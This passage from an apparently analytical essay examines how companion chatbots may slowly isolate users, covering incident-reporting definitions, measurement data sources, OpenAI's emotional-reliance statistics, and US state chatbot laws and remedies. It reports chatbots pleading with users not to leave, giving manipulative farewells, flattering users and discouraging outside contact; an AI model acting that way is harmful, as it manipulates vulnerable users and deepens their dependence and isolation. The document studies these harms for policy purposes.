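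Such records require a date, an event and an outcome, but their definitions are loose enough to include slow harm. Atherton and McGregor accept a traceable series of occurrences, and editors can date an ongoing episode from the first documented harm. Many governments use as a reference the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives it as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that directly or indirectly leads to harm, including harm to a person's health. Neither definition excludes five months of replies that encourage a tired woman to stay at home.

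Her case would still probably not get into the database. An editor would ask whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the AI, and nobody could be sure, since she was tired and new to the city. The editor would also need a source that documents the harm, but there is usually no public record when colleagues stop inviting someone to dinner. If researchers found the same pattern in a thousand users, editors would file their study as an "issue" rather than an incident, unless it identified particular cases.

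The editors of the AI Incident Database know that slow harm can be hard to date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database recorded the scandal even though it is unclear when the algorithm's faulty parts came into use or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues find it harder to handle harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them.

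The OECD's reporting form has no field for how often something happened, how long it lasted or whether it got worse. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria. Seven are mandatory, including the severity and type of harm, but the date of first occurrence is optional. A person reporting slow harm could tick "psychological" and mention overreliance. They could also describe the harm's frequency, duration and any worsening in the free-text description, but these details would be difficult to compare across reports.

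State reporting duties are much narrower. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says these include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes such a risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This definition would not cover people losing touch with a few friends each, even if it happened to ten thousand of them.

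Developers have 15 days to report an incident under SB 53, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to a November 2026 summary by The Paypers. These deadlines have to run from a specific moment, which is rarely possible to identify when harm builds slowly.

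### Four sources of data

An assessor who can't rely on incident reports could use company logs, user surveys, donated chat histories, or tests with simulated users. The table compares how well each can show the four criteria. No published study makes this comparison, so the entries are inferences from how the studies of chatbots and workers collected their data.

| Source | Repetition | Duration | Escalation | Power disparity | Main bias |
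|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Yes | Yes, if the company links a user's sessions | Yes | Partly, such as failed attempts to leave | The company decides what to count |
| User surveys | Roughly, from memory | Roughly, from memory | Only if repeated | Yes | Users overlook harm from replies they like |
| Donated histories | Yes | Yes, if complete | Yes | Partly | Volunteers may be unusual, and may leave chats out |
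| Simulated users | Only as a rate per opportunity | No | Only in the model's behaviour | No | The researchers write the user's part |

Company logs are the most complete source, but analysts often leave much of the information in them unused. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. They could see users asking for one ready-made romantic message after another, across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, but not whether the same person came back the next day. They still expect repeated instances to compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations shaped by those beliefs.

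Donated chat histories can cover several products, which no single company's logs do. If a user moves her companion to another app, she can donate her chats from both apps. But the donors in existing studies are few and often unusual, like the 19 people with delusions whose logs Mehta and colleagues analysed.

Simulated users can repeat the same test after every update without putting anyone at risk. They are good for measuring the chatbot's behavior, but they reveal little about harm because a simulated user cannot lose colleagues or spend evenings alone, even over six months of simulated chat. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* mentions new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Such tests may reveal whether a chatbot becomes less careful over time.

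Only a survey or an interview can establish what the user wanted and what happened outside the chat. The most useful study would therefore recruit volunteers who share their chat logs and also answer questions about their lives. Researchers could then take the dates from the logs and the outcome from the answers.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis or emotional reliance. It gives each estimate as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of all messages.

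| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning use, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. The categories overlap, so adding their percentages would count some people twice. The company also warns that a detector for rare conditions produces many false positives, and that small changes in method can greatly change the results.

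Small percentages of ChatGPT's users are still large numbers of people. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly users, which would put the emotionally attached group at about 1.2 million a week. That number doesn't reveal how long anyone stays in the group. Suppose that 800 million people use ChatGPT every week and OpenAI flags 1.2 million of them each week for 26 weeks. This makes 31.2 million weekly flags in total, which could come about in very different ways:

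- 1.2 million people, each flagged in all 26 weeks
- 2.6 million people, each flagged in 12 weeks
- 31.2 million people, each flagged in one week

The weekly share is 0.15% in every case, and it determines only the number of people multiplied by the average number of weeks each is flagged. Thirty-one million people who each had one emotional week after a breakup would be unremarkable, while 1.2 million people who were attached for half a year and neglected their friends would be a serious problem. OpenAI could distinguish the two by publishing how many of the users it flags in a week were also flagged in, say, 12 of the previous 24. The number of different people flagged per month or year would also help.

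The percentages also measure how many users seemed attached, not how often ChatGPT encouraged attachment. OpenAI assessed the chatbot's replies separately and estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut those that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, an automated grader passed 97% of the new model's replies, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians also preferred the new model, though across the company's mental health reviews generally, pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI did not report whether users became less attached after the update, which would help show whether slow harm had decreased.

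OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system that comes closer to following one person over time. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. In tests that spread the signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not report the underlying rates, so it is unclear how often the system still fails.

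Safety summaries show that a company can link separate conversations when it wants to. OpenAI uses them only for self-harm and harm to others, and keeps them for a limited time. It doesn't use them for emotional reliance, although of its published categories, that one most clearly takes time to develop.

### What the law requires

US states have written most of the country's rules for companion chatbots. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) identifies California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, as the first comprehensive one. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It exempts customer service bots and some game characters, but may cover an assistant that can meet a user's social needs.

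The duties mostly concern single moments. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. It must have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours during continuing use, it must also remind known minors that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

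From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The reports count notices rather than people and may not include any identifiers. A thousand referrals could mean a thousand people referred once each, or 20 people referred 50 times each.

An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to regulating patterns. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. An inspector would have to look at a series of rewards to tell whether they were unpredictable. The final law doesn't contain this duty. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced independent audits with self-reporting and limited the three-hour reminders to known minors, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

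California has since brought audits back for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. The law, named after Adam Raine, sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it also requires a yearly assessment of risks to children and a confidential independent audit. The yearly assessment could cover slow harm if an operator chose to look for it.

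New York has two laws. The first, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages. It requires regular reminders that the companion is not human, and a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The second, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), protects minors and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" design feature, including those that produce flattery, claim a personal relationship with the child or encourage the child to keep secrets. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

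New York's list for minors contains many of the mild acts that could add up to slow harm, but the law doesn't consider how often they occur. A feature is unsafe if it produces the banned output "at any point" in an interaction. This is easier to enforce than a rule about months of use, because a tester can find a violation in an afternoon. But it treats a chatbot that once calls a child's essay brilliant the same as one that does so every day. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Gluck's doubt about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general's rules could help to settle this by taking repetition into account.

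The same law may make slow harm harder to detect. It bars a companion chatbot from using a minor's health or personal information that it learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. This should weaken the attachment that comes from being remembered. But read literally, the law would also stop the chatbot from using a safety summary about a teenager who had mentioned suicide the day before.

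Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Oregon's law requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*). Washington's requires hourly reminders for minors and a protocol for recognizing eating disorders. Spencer Fane's *Hey Human, Don’t Forget I’m Not a Human* (2026) counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states by June 2026, so the rules may soon change again.

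None of the duties described here depends on the same act recurring over weeks or months. Reminders and time limits do take duration into account, but only the duration of use. Under SB 243, a teenager who talks happily to a chatbot about chess for three hours gets a reminder, but one whose companion criticizes her friends for five minutes every evening does not.

### What to do about a flagged pattern

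Reminders are the easiest response and the one lawmakers use most, but the evidence for them is poor. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research at the institute Data & Society, which interviewed users, therapists and developers. Most participants already knew that they weren't talking to a human and found comfort in the conversations anyway. Reminding them of this is unlikely to make them less dependent. Reminders to take a break can give users new information, because people can lose track of time. OpenAI added these to ChatGPT for long sessions but did not report whether anyone took a break.

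Changing the chatbot's behavior has better support. De Freitas and colleagues found that people left sooner after a plain farewell than after a manipulative one, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that a neutral model left people slightly more satisfied with their social lives than a sycophantic one did. These are small effects over short periods, but they come from randomized experiments on people, whereas OpenAI's 80% figure measures only the chatbot's replies.

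A company can make such a change for one flagged user or for everybody. Changing it for everybody seems better when a companion pleads with users not to leave, because hardly anyone loses much if the companion says goodbye politely, and the company doesn't have to work out who is suffering. Users who enjoy a clingy character could still ask for one.

Validation is harder to fix with one change for everyone, because a reply that isolates one person may help another recover. If the tired woman's assistant remembered that she hoped to make friends, it could ask whether she still wanted to when she declined a third invitation, and leave the decision to her. Nobody appears to have tested such a question over several months, and it might annoy her.

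Oduro proposes "downshifts", which reduce the intensity of a conversation after a certain time or when there are signs of a crisis. For example, a companion might become less effusive after an hour. The idea is plausible, but Oduro presents it as a recommendation and doesn't cite a trial. A sudden change of tone could also upset an attached user, as it probably upset the man whose companion changed when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

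Human review makes most sense when someone may be in immediate danger. OpenAI lets adults choose a contact who can be notified if the user may need support, and sends safety notifications to parents of teenagers. The case for review is weaker with slow harm, because most flags could be wrong and the reviewer would have to read intimate conversations to check them. Even a correct flag may not justify telling anyone. The man who can't take a week off from his companion might be mortified if his brother were alerted, and might then hide his use or move to an app with no safeguards.

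### The privacy objection

A company would have to follow a person's emotional life for months to find out whether a companion is slowly isolating them. Many people tell chatbots about shame and grief because they believe nobody is watching. If they learned that software was scoring their attachment, some would stop confiding, including people who have nobody else to talk to. The company could also use the scores to identify users who are too attached to leave and raise their prices. Surveillance is itself a sign of coercive control, which is a reason to be wary of a remedy that depends on it.

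A label such as "dependent" attached to an account reveals more than stored conversations that nobody reads, so adding labels is a concern even though companies already store the conversations. The label can also be wrong. OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's own tests, which is good but leaves room for mistaken notes about someone's state of mind. Deleting such notes quickly limits the damage, but it also removes evidence of harm that takes months to develop.

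Aggregation can avoid part of this conflict. A company could count one kind of chatbot reply, such as pleas to stay, in each four-week period instead of keeping notes on a user's feelings. After 24 weeks it would have six numbers per account and no need to keep any text for this purpose. It could publish how many accounts had, for example, at least ten pleas in each of three successive periods, along with the number of goodbyes. This would reveal repetition, duration and any rise in frequency across the product, but little about power and nothing about whether the users were harmed. Part of the method already exists, since Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations without reading individual chats. To measure duration, a company would also have to link each account's sessions.

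The six numbers would still be personal data. A high count suggests that someone talks to a companion a great deal and has trouble leaving. The company should therefore keep the numbers from the staff who set prices and send notifications, and delete them after the study period. Oduro recommends banning the use of chatbot data for advertising and requiring specific, revocable consent for any use that isn't essential.

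Opting in is a better basis for judgements about individuals. A user could ask for a monthly summary of how often the chatbot had discouraged outside contact or pleaded when the user said goodbye, and decide what to do about it. The user could also correct the summary, for instance by explaining that the quiet month was due to flu. But people who are worried would sign up, while the man who calls his companion the best relationship of his life probably would not, so opt-in monitoring can't show how common the problem is.

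Independent auditors could check the totals, since companies have an interest in finding few problems. They could test the counting software on simulated conversations with a known number of pleas, and examine a small sample of real conversations from users who had agreed. Oduro also wants companies to report their false positives and false negatives, which would show whether a low total meant few pleas or a poor detector. California's new audits for children will check compliance with a law that doesn't require operators to look for patterns, so an operator could pass every year without anyone counting the pleas. The audit results will also be confidential.

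The privacy objection is convincing against secretly scoring individual users, particularly if a score can trigger a call to their family. It is much weaker against counting a chatbot's own replies and publishing the totals, because a company can check whether its companion pleads too much without knowing which users are lonely.
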